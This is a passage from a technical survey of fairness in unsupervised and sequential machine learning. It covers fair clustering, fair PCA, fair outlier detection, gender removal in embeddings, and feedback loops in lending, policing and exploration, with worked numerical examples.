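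Chierichetti and colleagues wanted balanced clusters partly so that a later classifier couldn't use the cluster number as a substitute for race or sex. The lost accuracy follows from that aim, and may be acceptable where the law forbids such a substitute. But the lender should measure it, since borrowers bear some of the harm. A fair clustering also doesn't guarantee a fair final decision. Dickerson and colleagues cite Dwork and Ilvento's result that applying fair algorithms one after another does not necessarily preserve fairness.

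### Medical differences between groups

The Diabetes dataset is a standard test for balanced clustering. Chierichetti et al. and Backurs et al. both used it, but Dickerson et al. object that differences between groups can be medically informative. In a hypothetical hospital with 100 male and 100 female patients, 40 of the women and 10 of the men have a subtype of the disease that needs a different drug. An ordinary clustering might group these 50 people together. To balance that cluster perfectly, an algorithm could add 30 men who don't have the subtype or remove 30 women who do. Either way, a doctor who chose drugs by cluster would give 30 patients the wrong one.

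However, a cluster that is mostly women isn't necessarily a disease subtype. Long (2026), in *Capturing clinical heterogeneity*, warns that clusters in insurance claims and electronic health records can reflect where the data came from instead of real clinical differences, and can encode existing inequalities. Balancing the cluster by sex would hide the subtype if it is real, and wouldn't correct the records if they were the cause. To tell which it is, researchers need evidence from outside the clustering, such as whether the patients respond differently to treatment. Long proposes a five-layer validation framework and a reporting standard called CREST, and notes that few clustering studies have changed clinical practice.

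In a 2026 review of fairness in unsupervised healthcare AI, Adouani and colleagues sorted existing approaches into five families, including representation parity, individual fairness and welfare-based methods. They found that researchers often chose a definition of fairness without tying it to a clinical or ethical goal, and made limited use of clinical expertise. This is a more general form of the objection to the Diabetes tests. A hospital can't say which differences between patient groups are unfair until it knows what it wants the groups for.

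### Weaknesses of the test datasets

Most experiments on fair clustering use tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning datasets, some about two decades old. Dickerson and colleagues complain that papers rarely explain why a dataset suits clustering, which features they left out, or how they measured distance. For example, Bera and colleagues ran k-means on the Bank data and another team ran hierarchical clustering on the same records, though different algorithms can return very different clusters. Such choices can go badly wrong, as in the Census tests where survey weights made up most of the distance.

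They also object that researchers demonstrate their guarantees on many values of $k$, the number of clusters, when a dataset should have a true number. This seems to conflict with their point that clustering has no ground truth. The weaker claim that the number should suit the purpose seems right, for example when a lender can afford only five marketing campaigns.

More seriously, none of the usual datasets records a clustering that treated people unfairly. Dickerson and colleagues say a thorough test would start from such a case and show that a fair algorithm improves welfare or reduces the unfairness. Without one, researchers can show only that their algorithm changes the metrics it was designed to change.

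### When clusters carry unequal benefits

The main defence of balance is that different clusters can get different treatment. If a company advertises well-paid jobs to one customer segment and badly paid jobs to another, and the first segment is mostly men, few women will see the better jobs. *Welfare-Centric Clustering* (Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern, 2025) notes that if the clusters were balanced, any such difference would affect each group in proportion to its size. The critique, which shares three of its four authors with that paper, also accepts this point, since its utility model includes $L$.

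Balance has the practical advantage of working even when the designer doesn't know which cluster will get the better treatment. When the designer does know, fair labeled clustering is enough. This defence of balance is therefore strongest for general-purpose segmentation. It is weak for polling places if they all offer much the same service and differ mainly in distance and queueing time.

### Polling places in Florida and North Carolina

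In *Measuring and mitigating voting access disparities* (2022), Abbasi, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues studied polling places in Florida and North Carolina in the 2020 US election. Dickerson and colleagues single it out as a detailed practical application of fair clustering. The states' voter rolls include each person's race and address, and Abbasi's team could locate the voter and the polling place for 11.8 million people in Florida and 5.3 million in North Carolina. They measured each voter's distance to the polling place and used the number of voters assigned to it as a rough guide to waiting times.

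Distances in miles made white voters look worse off than Black voters, probably because more of them live in rural areas. But a mile matters less to someone who drives everywhere. Abbasi and colleagues therefore divided each distance by the distance to the voter's nearest school or library, and this reversed the order:

| | Actual distance (mean miles) | Relative to nearest school or library (median) | Distance with fair k-median (mean miles) |
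|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, white | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| Florida, Hispanic | 0.89 | 1.26 | 0.58 |
| Florida, Black | 0.87 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| North Carolina, white | 1.69 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| North Carolina, Black | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.06 |

Dividing by the typical distance to other voters in the precinct gave yet another order. Abbasi and colleagues prefer the comparison with schools and libraries, but admit that it would hide a disadvantage if the same people also lived far from those.

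The last column shows the results of socially fair k-median, which chose sites from existing polling places, schools and libraries. The original algorithm can't handle millions of voters, so the researchers first replaced each racial group with a coreset, a small weighted sample that gives nearly the same average distance for any choice of sites. The new sites brought the median relative distance to 1 for every racial group in both states. In Glades County, Florida, the gap between the groups with the longest and shortest median distances fell from 6.26 miles to 1.21.

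Every group in the table gained, the opposite of the school example. But it is unclear how much of the gain came from fairness, because the main comparison is with the real polling places, not the sites that ordinary k-median would choose. The algorithm also measured distance in plain miles. In Florida, white voters had the longest average distance before and after, so the objective gave them priority, and the relative improvement for Hispanic and Black voters was a by-product. This supports the critique's argument that designers must say what people's utility is before they optimise it.

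Reducing voters' distances to polling sites can make some sites crowded. Capping each site at 1.5 times the average number of voters per site required 690 extra sites in Florida and 432 in North Carolina, and a cap of 1.1 times required 1,472 and 915. These results are all calculations, and no election office moved a polling place because of them. The method also ignores precinct boundaries, and Abbasi and colleagues suggest that universal voting by mail might help voters more than any choice of sites.

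### Algorithms that optimise welfare

The 2024 critique offered no algorithm for maximising welfare. Zhang and colleagues supplied two, based on a cost for each group $h$:

$$D_h=\frac{\lambda\cdot\text{distance}_h+(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{misrepresentation}_h}{\text{size of group }h}.$$

The distance is summed over the group's members, with each distance squared for k-means. Misrepresentation is how far the group's share of a cluster falls outside an allowed range, multiplied by the cluster's size and summed over all clusters. One algorithm minimises the largest $D_h$ and the other minimises the sum. The first picks centres with a socially fair algorithm, then assigns people to them with a linear program and rounds the result. If the socially fair algorithm is an $\alpha$-approximation, the final k-median solution is within a factor of $2+\alpha$ of the best possible, plus a small term that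 shrinks as the dataset grows.

In the example of towns X and Y, minimising the largest $D_h$ favours swapping ten people of each colour over moving 20 people of one colour, so the burden no longer falls on one group. But someone still has to choose $\lambda$. With no tolerance for imbalance, each exchange of one red and one blue person lowers both groups' misrepresentation by 2 and raises both groups' total distance by the distance between the towns. At $\lambda=0.5$, exchanges are worthwhile only if the towns are less than 2 units apart. That limit is 2 kilometres if the designer measures in kilometres but 3.2 kilometres if she measures in miles, so $\lambda$ has no meaning until someone decides how much travel a mixed cluster is worth.

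Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithms on Adult, Bank and two other UCI datasets. At $\lambda=0.5$, the first algorithm had a lower worst-group cost than ordinary, socially fair and bounded-cost clustering, while the second did about as well as the bounded-cost method. These tests don't show that people would be better off, because they scored the results with the formula the algorithms minimise and used the kind of data that was unsuitable according to the critique.

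Other researchers have taken up the critique unevenly. *Fair Clustering via Alignment* (2025) still equates the lowest clustering cost with the highest utility. The impact statement in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) is more cautious and describes the paper's fairness measure as a statistical criterion that doesn't guarantee fairness in later decisions.

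## Dimension reduction, outlier detection and learned representations

Many unsupervised methods produce output that is used in a later step. A lender might compress its customer records before clustering them, flag unusual accounts for an investigator, or turn application letters into numbers that a classifier can use. Any of these methods can disadvantage a group before anyone makes a decision about a person.

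### Compressing records with principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many features with a few combinations of them. It finds the $d$ directions along which the data vary most, and describes each person by their position along those directions. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between a person's record and the best approximation these $d$ numbers allow. If $P$ is the projection onto the chosen directions and the data are centred at zero, PCA solves

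$$\min_P\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|x_i-Px_i\|^2.$$

Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, ran PCA on a public collection of face photographs, each 42 × 42 pixels (1,764 numbers). The average error was higher for women's faces than for men's, by up to about 10% of the total error at 20 dimensions. To test whether the mix of faces caused this gap, they drew samples of 1,000 in which men and women were equally likely. The gap remained, so balancing the data doesn't always remove it.

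For example, suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women and two features. The men differ from one another only in the first feature, with a variance of 4, and the women only in the second, with a variance of 3. If PCA can keep only one dimension, it keeps the first feature, so the men's average error is 0 and the women's is 3. A direction that mixes the two features could give both groups an error of 1.71, while raising the overall average only from 1.5 to 1.71.

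Ordinary PCA is also unstable here. If the women's variance rose just above 4, PCA would switch to the second feature and all the error would be in the men's data. In *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness*, Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues (2019) found such switches between samples from the same distribution, while a fair version of PCA gave stable results.

### Fair PCA and the extra dimension

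A group may have a high error simply because its records are hard to compress. Samadi and colleagues therefore compare losses, where a group's loss is its average error minus the lowest average error it could have if it had all $d$ dimensions to itself. Their fair PCA applies the min-max idea from socially fair clustering to these losses:

$$\min_P\ \max\{\text{loss}_A(P),\ \text{loss}_B(P)\}.$$

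They proved that the two groups have equal losses in any optimal solution. On the face photographs, this shared loss was roughly midway between the women's and the men's losses under ordinary PCA, so the women's loss fell and the men's rose.

The problem is difficult because PCA must either keep a direction or drop it. Samadi and colleagues first solve an easier version in which each direction can have a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to at most $d$. They then adjust the solution, without making it worse, until at most two weights are fractions, and those two add up to 1. For $d=5$, four directions might have full weight and two might have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Each person is then represented by six numbers instead of five, and the sixth is the extra dimension in the paper's title.

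Tantipongpipat and colleagues later proved that two groups don't need the extra dimension. For $k$ groups, they need at most

$$\left\lfloor\sqrt{2k+\tfrac14}-\tfrac32\right\rfloor$$

extra dimensions, which is one for three groups and three for ten. The original method could need nine for ten groups. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard if the number of groups can grow, even when the target is a single dimension.

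Fair PCA is now fast for two groups. On the face photographs with 200 dimensions, the method in *Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization* (2025) took 8.7 seconds, compared with 4.7 for ordinary PCA and 58 for the original approach. It extends to three groups, but how to extend it to four or more is an open question. Analysts often compute many dimensions and then use only the first few, which may not be fair even if the full set is. The method in *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025) addresses this by adding one dimension at a time. On the COMPAS data, it kept the two groups' losses equal at each step for up to seven dimensions.

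All these methods require data on who belongs to which group. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) instead searches for the groups in the data between which PCA's performance differs most, checks which traits explain the division, and passes the groups to fair PCA.

### How much fairness to ask for

Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, minimise the average error plus $\lambda$ times the largest group loss. They proved that a small $\lambda$ usually reduces the largest loss in proportion to $\lambda$ but raises the average error only in proportion to $\lambda^2$, because ordinary PCA already minimises the average error and small changes near a minimum barely increase it. The two-feature example is an exception. Tilting the direction slightly barely changes the women's loss either, so any $\lambda$ below 1/6 leaves the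 solution unchanged.

They tested the method on activity records from 6,055 Americans who wore wrist monitors for a week. Each record had 288 numbers, one for every five minutes of the day, and the method reduced these to two. The table shows each age group's median loss over 30 random splits at $\lambda=0.1$, for people whose records were not used to fit the model.

| Age | Ordinary PCA | Fair PCA |
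|---|---|---|
| 6–17 | 291 | 237 |
| 18–39 | 151 | 179 |
| 40–64 | 85 | 108 |
| 65 and over | 132 | 150 |

The largest loss fell by a median of 18.5%, and the average error rose by only 0.05%. But all three adult groups did worse, so whether this is an improvement depends on how much priority the worst-off group should have.

Minimising only the largest loss worked best on the training records but not on the held-out ones. Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov (2022), in *Towards Fair Unsupervised Learning*, had warned that this could happen, since classifiers with all measured bias removed sometimes do worse on new data. They replace the maximum with a softer function of the group costs $z_k$ and weights $w_k$:

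$$\frac1\alpha\log\sum_k w_k e^{\alpha z_k}.$$

For two equally weighted groups with costs of 1 and 3, this function is close to the average of 2 when $\alpha$ is near 0, about 2.4 when $\alpha=1$, and close to the maximum of 3 when $\alpha$ is very large. It also works for k-means and several other methods.

None of these experiments used the compressed data to make a decision. A lower error for women's faces might make a later face recognition system more accurate for women, but only if the recovered detail is useful for recognition. Xu and colleagues say their criterion doesn't cover fairness in later decisions.

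### Why a small group can look suspicious

An outlier detector scores how unusual each record is and flags the records with the highest scores, often so that a person can investigate them for fraud or abuse. Many detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it from them. The outlier score is the reconstruction error, so if a group's records are harder to reconstruct, its members will get higher outlier scores.

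An outlier detector can flag a group more often simply because the group is small. An autoencoder is trained to reduce total error, so in a dataset of 900 majority and 100 minority customers, learning the majority's patterns reduces that error more. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020), in *FairOD*, simulated two groups and made one progressively smaller relative to the other. The smaller group's outlier scores rose and the detector flagged more of its members, although group membership was unrelated to being a true outlier. If investigators' findings then become training labels for a classifier, the bias can spread to the classifier, because those labels come mostly from the group they investigated most.

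Fairness could mean flagging equal shares of both groups, or catching equal shares of each group's true outliers. These correspond to demographic parity and equal opportunity, except that the "favourable" decision is now a harmful one. In this invented example, a bank meets the first requirement but not the second:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 900 | 100 |
| Fraudulent | 45 | 5 |
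| Flagged | 45 | 5 |
| Flagged and fraudulent | 36 | 1 |

The bank flags 5% of each group, but catches 80% of the fraud in the majority and only 20% in the minority. Four of the five minority customers it flags are innocent. If it investigates all 50 flagged accounts, it learns how many are fraudulent, but not how many fraudulent accounts it missed. It therefore can't estimate either group's true positive rate without also investigating some of the other 950.

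Equal flag rates are easy to check without labels, but they rule out a perfect detector if fraud is more common in one group. Demographic parity in lending has the same drawback.

### FairOD and its limits

An early fair detector, FairLOF by Deepak P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, adjusted a method that compares each record with its neighbours. Shekhar and colleagues object that FairLOF needs the protected attribute whenever it scores someone, which may be illegal in areas such as employment. Their own detector, FairOD, uses the attribute only in training. It is an autoencoder that minimises

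$$\alpha L_{\text{error}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{parity}}+\gamma L_{\text{ranking}}.$$

$L_{\text{error}}$ is the usual reconstruction error, and $L_{\text{parity}}$ is the correlation between outlier scores and group membership. These two terms alone would let the detector meet its target by flagging minority customers more or less at random. $L_{\text{ranking}}$ discourages this by penalising changes to an ordinary autoencoder's ranking of the members of each group, especially near the top.

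This ranking stands in for true positive rates, which nobody can measure, and works only if the ordinary autoencoder ranks people correctly within each group. That assumption is most doubtful for small groups, whose patterns the autoencoder has learned least well.

Shekhar and colleagues tested FairOD on four real datasets and two synthetic ones. Its average score for equality of flag rates was nine times that of the ordinary autoencoder and close to the ideal value, with about the same detection accuracy. The researchers also used labels that the detectors didn't see to check accuracy within each group. FairOD's accuracy was nearly equal across groups, and it did better than methods that first removed group information from the data and then ran an ordinary detector. However, the labels did not always mark people who would naturally seem suspicious. In the Adult data, for example, the "outliers"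 were people who earned more than $50,000.

Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, put FairOD and three ordinary detectors through a harder test. They simulated 1,000 people in each of two groups with the same rate of true outliers, then introduced one problem at a time into the second group's data. FairOD coped well when that group became smaller. It did worse in three other cases:

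- When the group had fewer true outliers, FairOD flagged a larger share of its members than the share who were true outliers, so more of the people it flagged there were innocent.
- When the group's features were noisier and the outliers were scattered, accuracy fell and the group had more false alarms.
- When some members misreported their group and related features, innocent members again faced more false alarms.

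No detector was best in every case, and the same data problem could hurt different groups depending on the detector. When the second group became smaller, an isolation forest, which scores people by how few random cuts separate them from everyone else, flagged too many of that group's members. Local outlier factor, which compares people only with their neighbours, flagged too few of them and caused more false alarms in the larger group. In the noisy-feature test, the groups had equal sizes and equal rates of true outliers, so here too balanced data didn't prevent unequal treatment. Ding and colleagues add that natural differences in how varied the groups are could have the same effect, even without errors in data collection.

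A bank would probably get worse results than these, because Ding and colleagues used the true labels to choose the best settings for the ordinary detectors. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that people using unsupervised methods don't have such labels.

Researchers have recently extended fair outlier detection to networks, such as social media accounts and their connections. In *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) train an autoencoder to keep part of its reconstruction the same when they switch each person's protected attribute. They report fairer results with competitive detection performance. But the switch doesn't change the person's connections or other features, which often reveal their group too.

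### Measuring and removing gender in word embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns for a word, a sentence or an image. Models such as word2vec learn word embeddings from unlabelled text and give similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. If "nurse" often appears near "she", its embedding will reflect that.

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured gender associations in word embeddings in 2016. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes how they combined differences such as "she" minus "he" and "woman" minus "man" into a gender direction, then scored each word by its position along that direction. They found stereotypes such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, modelled on a psychological test of implicit associations. It measures, for example, whether career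 words are closer to male names than family words are.

To remove the association, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the gender component from words that should be neutral. If $g$ is the gender direction with length 1, a word $w$ becomes

$$w'=w-(w\cdot g)\,g.$$

Every such word then scores 0 on the gender direction, but the old grouping can still be recovered from the rest of the embedding. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the first being the gender component, with "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" at (0.5, 0.7) and "mechanic" at (−0.6, −0.7). After the subtraction they are at (0, 0.8), (0, 0.7) and (0, −0.7), so "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "mechanic".

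Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that this happens in real embeddings. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), words still clustered by gender after Bolukbasi's method and in GN-GloVe, a model trained to keep gender separate from the rest of the embedding. A score of 0 on the removed direction is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone. A better check is a recovery test, in which a researcher trains a new classifier to predict the protected attribute from the altered embeddings.

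### Whether removal now survives a recovery test

Samadi and colleagues aim to represent each group equally well, but the "fair PCA" in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) aims to hide which group people belong to. It chooses directions along which both groups have the same average, which guarantees that no linear function of the compressed data is correlated with group membership. If both groups follow bell curves of the same shape, no other function can reveal the group either.

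With other data, the guarantee can offer almost no protection. Suppose all the men have the value 0 along some direction, while half the women have −1 and half have +1. Both groups average 0, but a classifier can identify everyone's sex by checking whether the value is 0. Kleindessner and colleagues note that a linear projection can't always remove all group information. They also cite work in which a strong enough classifier recovered the group even from representations that neural networks had been trained to make fair.

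Some recent methods leave protected attributes recoverable even by a linear classifier. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tested SFID, an existing method that replaces the numbers in an embedding that are most informative about a protected attribute. The study used embeddings from vision-language models, which represent images and captions in the same space. It replaced 100 of the 512 numbers in embeddings of face photographs, then trained linear classifiers to predict gender, race and age. The replacement barely affected the classifiers' accuracy, whereas removing all linear information would have reduced it to about 50% for gender, 14% for race and 11% for age.

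We should expect this if the information is spread widely. If each of the 512 numbers held an equal, independent hint about gender, deleting 100 would reduce the statistical separation between men and women by only about 10%. The study proposes removing whole directions instead. That suits information spread over many numbers, but gender may also occupy many directions. *Is She Even Relevant?* cites a 2020 argument that word embeddings distribute gender across hundreds of them.

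Failing to recover information from a representation doesn't prove that it was removed, either. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes an auditor who trains linear classifiers, called probes, on a language model's internal representations. A probe can perfectly separate pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", while another test of the same model seems to detect no gender information. The second result may only mean that the probe was too weak. Methods that erase a linear subspace are especially likely to look successful in such an audit, because they assume that bias is linear and a linear probe can only detect linear bias.

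Removing more directions can also remove useful information. In modern language models, a word's embedding depends on the sentence, so the embedding of "nurse" may encode the gender of the particular person it refers to. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) explains that the early projection methods apply the same change everywhere, so they delete this legitimate information along with the stereotype and make the embeddings less useful.

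The evidence that any current method permanently removes a protected attribute is weak. Projection can prevent the linear classifiers it was designed for from recovering the attribute, but a different classifier may still recover it. It is also unclear how much this matters in practice, since a system may contain information about gender without using it, and probe accuracy doesn't reliably predict harm in later tasks. A lender that feeds embedded application letters to a classifier would learn more by comparing each group's approval and error rates with and without the removal step than by probing the embeddings.

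## How an agent's decisions distort what it learns about each group

A reinforcement-learning agent's decisions determine whom it gets data on. If its early estimate for a group is too low, the agent may stop making the decisions that would reveal the mistake.

### When a lender stops too early

Suppose that 80% of applicants in each of two groups would repay, but the lender doesn't know this. It makes initial loans to each group, calculates the share repaid, and stops lending to any group whose share is below 60%. Group A is large and gets 100 initial loans. Group B is small and gets five.

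The lender shuts out group B if at most two of the five borrowers repay. The probability of this is

$$0.2^5+5(0.8)(0.2)^4+10(0.8)^2(0.2)^3\approx 0.058,$$

or 5.8%. To shut out group A, at least 41 of the 100 borrowers would have to default, and the chance of that is below one in 100,000. The groups are equally creditworthy and the rule is the same for both, but only the small group runs a real risk of exclusion.

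Once the lender stops lending to a group, it gets no data to correct an estimate that is too low. If two of group B's five borrowers repaid, the estimate stays at 40% permanently. The lender does correct an estimate that is too high, because it keeps lending and soon sees some defaults. Further reviews therefore only add to the exclusions, and a second review after ten loans raises the total chance of exclusion to 7.3%.

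A little exploration would usually fix this. If the lender made five more loans to the group that repaid two of five, the group's observed repayment rate would have a 74% chance of returning to at least 60%.

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, found the same problem in a model of hiring. The firms in the model aren't prejudiced, the groups are equally skilled, and every firm can see how previous hires turned out. But the firms must learn separately for each group how to interpret a CV or a recommendation letter. If they underestimate the minority after a few unlucky hires, even the most skilled minority candidate tends to look worse than a majority candidate. Firms then rarely hire from the minority, so they don't learn that they were wrong. The average loss from hiring the wrong person shrinks towards zero when the groups are the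 same size, but when the sizes differ, the expected total loss keeps growing roughly in proportion to the number of hires.

Komiyama and Noda propose a temporary subsidy for hiring from groups with little data. It ends once there are enough records for ordinary hiring to keep improving the estimates, so its total cost hardly grows with the number of firms. They are less sure about the Rooney Rule, a policy from American football that requires employers to interview at least one minority finalist. An interview can reveal skill that the firm's estimate missed, but the rule can also cause a skilled majority candidate to lose out on a job. They think it works better as a temporary measure too.

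### Police patrols and the urn model

A lender misses information about people it rejects, while police collect more about the places they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the policing case with an urn of red and black balls, representing recorded crimes in areas A and B respectively. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the area it represents, and return the ball. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

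If both areas have the same crime rate, each area's share of the patrols settles at a random level. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. But if the police discover a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, they eventually send every patrol to B. On average, B's share of the new balls is always slightly higher than its share of the existing ones, so its share of the total keeps growing.

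Reports from residents reduce the distortion because they don't depend on where the police go, but they don't remove it. Suppose the crime rate is 10% in Area A and 30% in Area B, and the model gives equal weight to reported and discovered crimes. Area A has 25% of the crime, but the paper's formula gives it only 18% of the patrols.

The correction is to discard some of the discovered crimes, keeping each record with a probability equal to the other area's share of the patrols. Suppose the police spend 90 days in A and 10 in B, and discover a crime on a tenth of the days in each. They record nine crimes in A and one in B. If they keep each record from A with a probability of 10% and each record from B with a probability of 90%, the expected number of records kept is 0.9 for each area.

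Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had seven, although estimates of drug use suggested that the first had only about 1.6 times as much drug crime. The uncorrected urn sent all the patrols to the first area, while the corrected one settled near the intended share of 61%. Filtering the records also improved the predictions of PredPol, a commercial system that police departments used, although they remained noisy.

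The correction relies on police discovering crimes, and residents reporting them, at rates that match the true crime rates. If officers stop people more readily in one area, balancing the number of visits won't remove that bias.

### Users who leave

People can also remove themselves from the data. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied services such as speech recognition, where users who get poor results are more likely to leave. If the company retrains its model on the remaining users, it has less data from the group it served badly, and the service gets worse for that group.

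This can happen even if the groups start out equal. In one of their examples, a service must choose a single setting for everyone. Half the users want −1 and half want +1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from their preferred setting. The best compromise is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. In each round, a share $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of the users stay (37% at a loss of 1), and equal numbers of new users join the two groups.

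This state is fair but unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger, the best average setting moves towards it, so more of its members stay and fewer of the other group's members do. Each round multiplies a small imbalance by $3/e$, or about 1.1. Eventually the setting is almost exactly what the larger group wants. The smaller group's loss is then close to 4, and fewer than 2% of its users stay from one round to the next.

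Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy gives more weight to people with high losses. For a loss $\ell$ and a cutoff $\eta$, it minimises the average of

$$\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)^2.$$

People whose loss is below the cutoff don't count, and those far above it count heavily. With a suitable cutoff, this limits every group's average loss without data on who belongs to which group. The company needs only a lower bound on the size of the smallest group.

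To test the method, researchers asked crowd workers to retype tweets, some in African-American English and others in standard American English, with the help of autocomplete systems. They used the 1,000 responses to simulate which users would stay over time. For African-American English, median satisfaction was 4.0 out of 5 with the new method and 3.7 with ordinary training, and 85% of simulated users stayed instead of 70%. Results for standard English were only slightly worse. However, the researchers assigned the tweets, so the workers didn't necessarily speak the dialect, and the departures were simulated rather than observed.

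Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions. The people with the highest losses may not be the group that has historically faced discrimination, and some may simply be outliers.

### Who bears the cost of exploration

Exploration helps an agent learn what it doesn't know, but some people will receive a loan, treatment or route that turns out to be worse. Researchers measure this loss as regret, the difference between the reward from the best available choice and the reward from the choice the agent made.

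*Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) compares people who explore with people who learn by watching them. A diner who relies on her own experience has to keep trying restaurants that seem worse, in case she was unlucky the first time. Her total regret grows with the logarithm of the number of meals. A diner with the same tastes who can see her choices and ratings can keep his total regret below a constant, however many meals he eats.

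An agent that serves several groups can create the same inequality. Baek and Farias (2021) give an example in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* that can be put in medical terms. Suppose group A can take treatment 1 or 2, and group B can take treatment 1 or 3. Doctors know that treatment 2 works for 60% of patients and treatment 3 for 80%. Treatment 1 is new, and they don't know that it works for 50%. Testing it on a patient lowers the expected success rate by 10 percentage points in group A and 30 in group B, so the policy with the smallest total loss tests it only on group A. Group B then benefits from the results without bearing any of the loss.

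Their alternative compares each group's regret with what it would have been if the group had learned alone. The reduction is the group's gain from sharing data, and the fair policy maximises the product of all the groups' gains. In the example, the policy with the lowest total regret gives group A no gain, so the product is zero.

Baek and Farias applied this to warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They used a model fitted to patient records to calculate the long-run regret for three racial groups:

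| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Fair sharing | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

When total regret is lowest, group C bears 90% of it and gains little from the other groups' data. Fair sharing reduces group C's regret by about a quarter and raises the total by only 1%. But group B's regret more than quadruples, so some patients would get worse doses to spread the burden. These figures are calculated from a fitted model, and no patient was dosed based on them.

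*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) showed that a minority can be worse off because the majority uses the same system. In its example, a navigation service learns which of two bridges is faster. Majority drivers, who are 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge. Most minority drivers can reach only the bottom bridge, but 5% of them can reach both.

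A common way to explore is to favour the option with less data. The majority supplies so much data on the top bridge that the service sends minority drivers over the bottom one when they can use either. Without the majority, the service would have more data on the bottom bridge and would send these drivers over the top one. The majority's presence therefore slows them down if the top bridge is faster and helps them if the bottom one is. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always match the better of the outcomes with and without the majority.

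Baek and Farias object that the example is somewhat pathological because it shrinks the difference between the bridges as the number of users grows, so the service never has enough data to tell them apart. If the difference is fixed and the service runs for long enough, the majority can only help. This seems right about the long run, but early users are still worse off, and a small minority may remain in that early stage for a long time.

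Raghavan and colleagues also found a case where exploration is unnecessary. If people's features vary enough at random, a greedy algorithm, which always picks the option that currently looks best, will try a wide enough range of options anyway, and the harm from the majority's presence almost disappears. Komiyama and Noda's firms are also greedy but can underestimate a minority permanently. The results differ because Raghavan and colleagues assume the same relationship between features and outcomes in both groups, so data on the majority also help the algorithm learn about the minority, whereas Komiyama and Noda's firms have to learn a separate relationship for each group. A lender that wants to rely on greedy decisions should therefore first check whether income or credit record predicts repayment equally well in both groups, which it can't do for a group it has hardly lent to.

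### Exploring where uncertainty is greatest

In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) argue that applicants shouldn't suffer because a lender has little data on people like them. One of their proposals is to explore only among applicants whose confidence interval includes the approval threshold.

This would often prevent the mistake in the five-loan example. By the usual rough formula, a 40% repayment rate from five loans has a 95% interval of about 43 percentage points either way. The interval includes the 60% threshold, so the lender would have reason to keep testing. After 100 loans, the same rate would have an interval of only 10 points either way, and the lender could stop with more confidence.

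Choosing at random whom to explore has its own problems. Two applicants with identical records may get different decisions, which Lee and colleagues warn could violate European non-discrimination law. Random decisions may also be unacceptable in criminal justice or employment, and customers may not see them as fair. The benefits can also take time to appear. In an earlier study by Kilbertus and colleagues, policies with some randomness overtook a fixed rule only after 50 rounds.

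Lee and colleagues compared five methods on ten quarters of synthetic loan applications. When the data contained historical and measurement bias, the fairest method was one that also counted the estimated outcomes of loans the lender didn't make, and it didn't reduce profits. The exploration methods did about as well as a lender that didn't explore, so the simulations are little evidence that exploration itself helps. It's also unclear why the fairest method succeeded, because the paper defines the rejection of an applicant who would have repaid the loan as a loss to the lender, but the formula it gives for training counts it as a gain.

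### Estimating the outcomes of rejected applicants

Selective labels are outcomes seen only for people who received a particular decision, and they can hide unfairness as well as creditworthiness. The lender in the earlier example approved 50 of the 60 people who would repay in group A (83%) and 25 of the 40 in group B (62.5%). It sees repayments only from people it approved, so its own records would give a true positive rate of 100% for both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that an equal opportunity gap measured this way is always zero.

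The lender could train a model to predict whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, but this can also mislead. Suppose the model correctly estimates that 10 of the rejected applicants in group A would have repaid, but estimates 5 in group B when the true number is 15. The calculated rates are 50/60 and 25/30, both 83%, which hides the true gap of 21 points.
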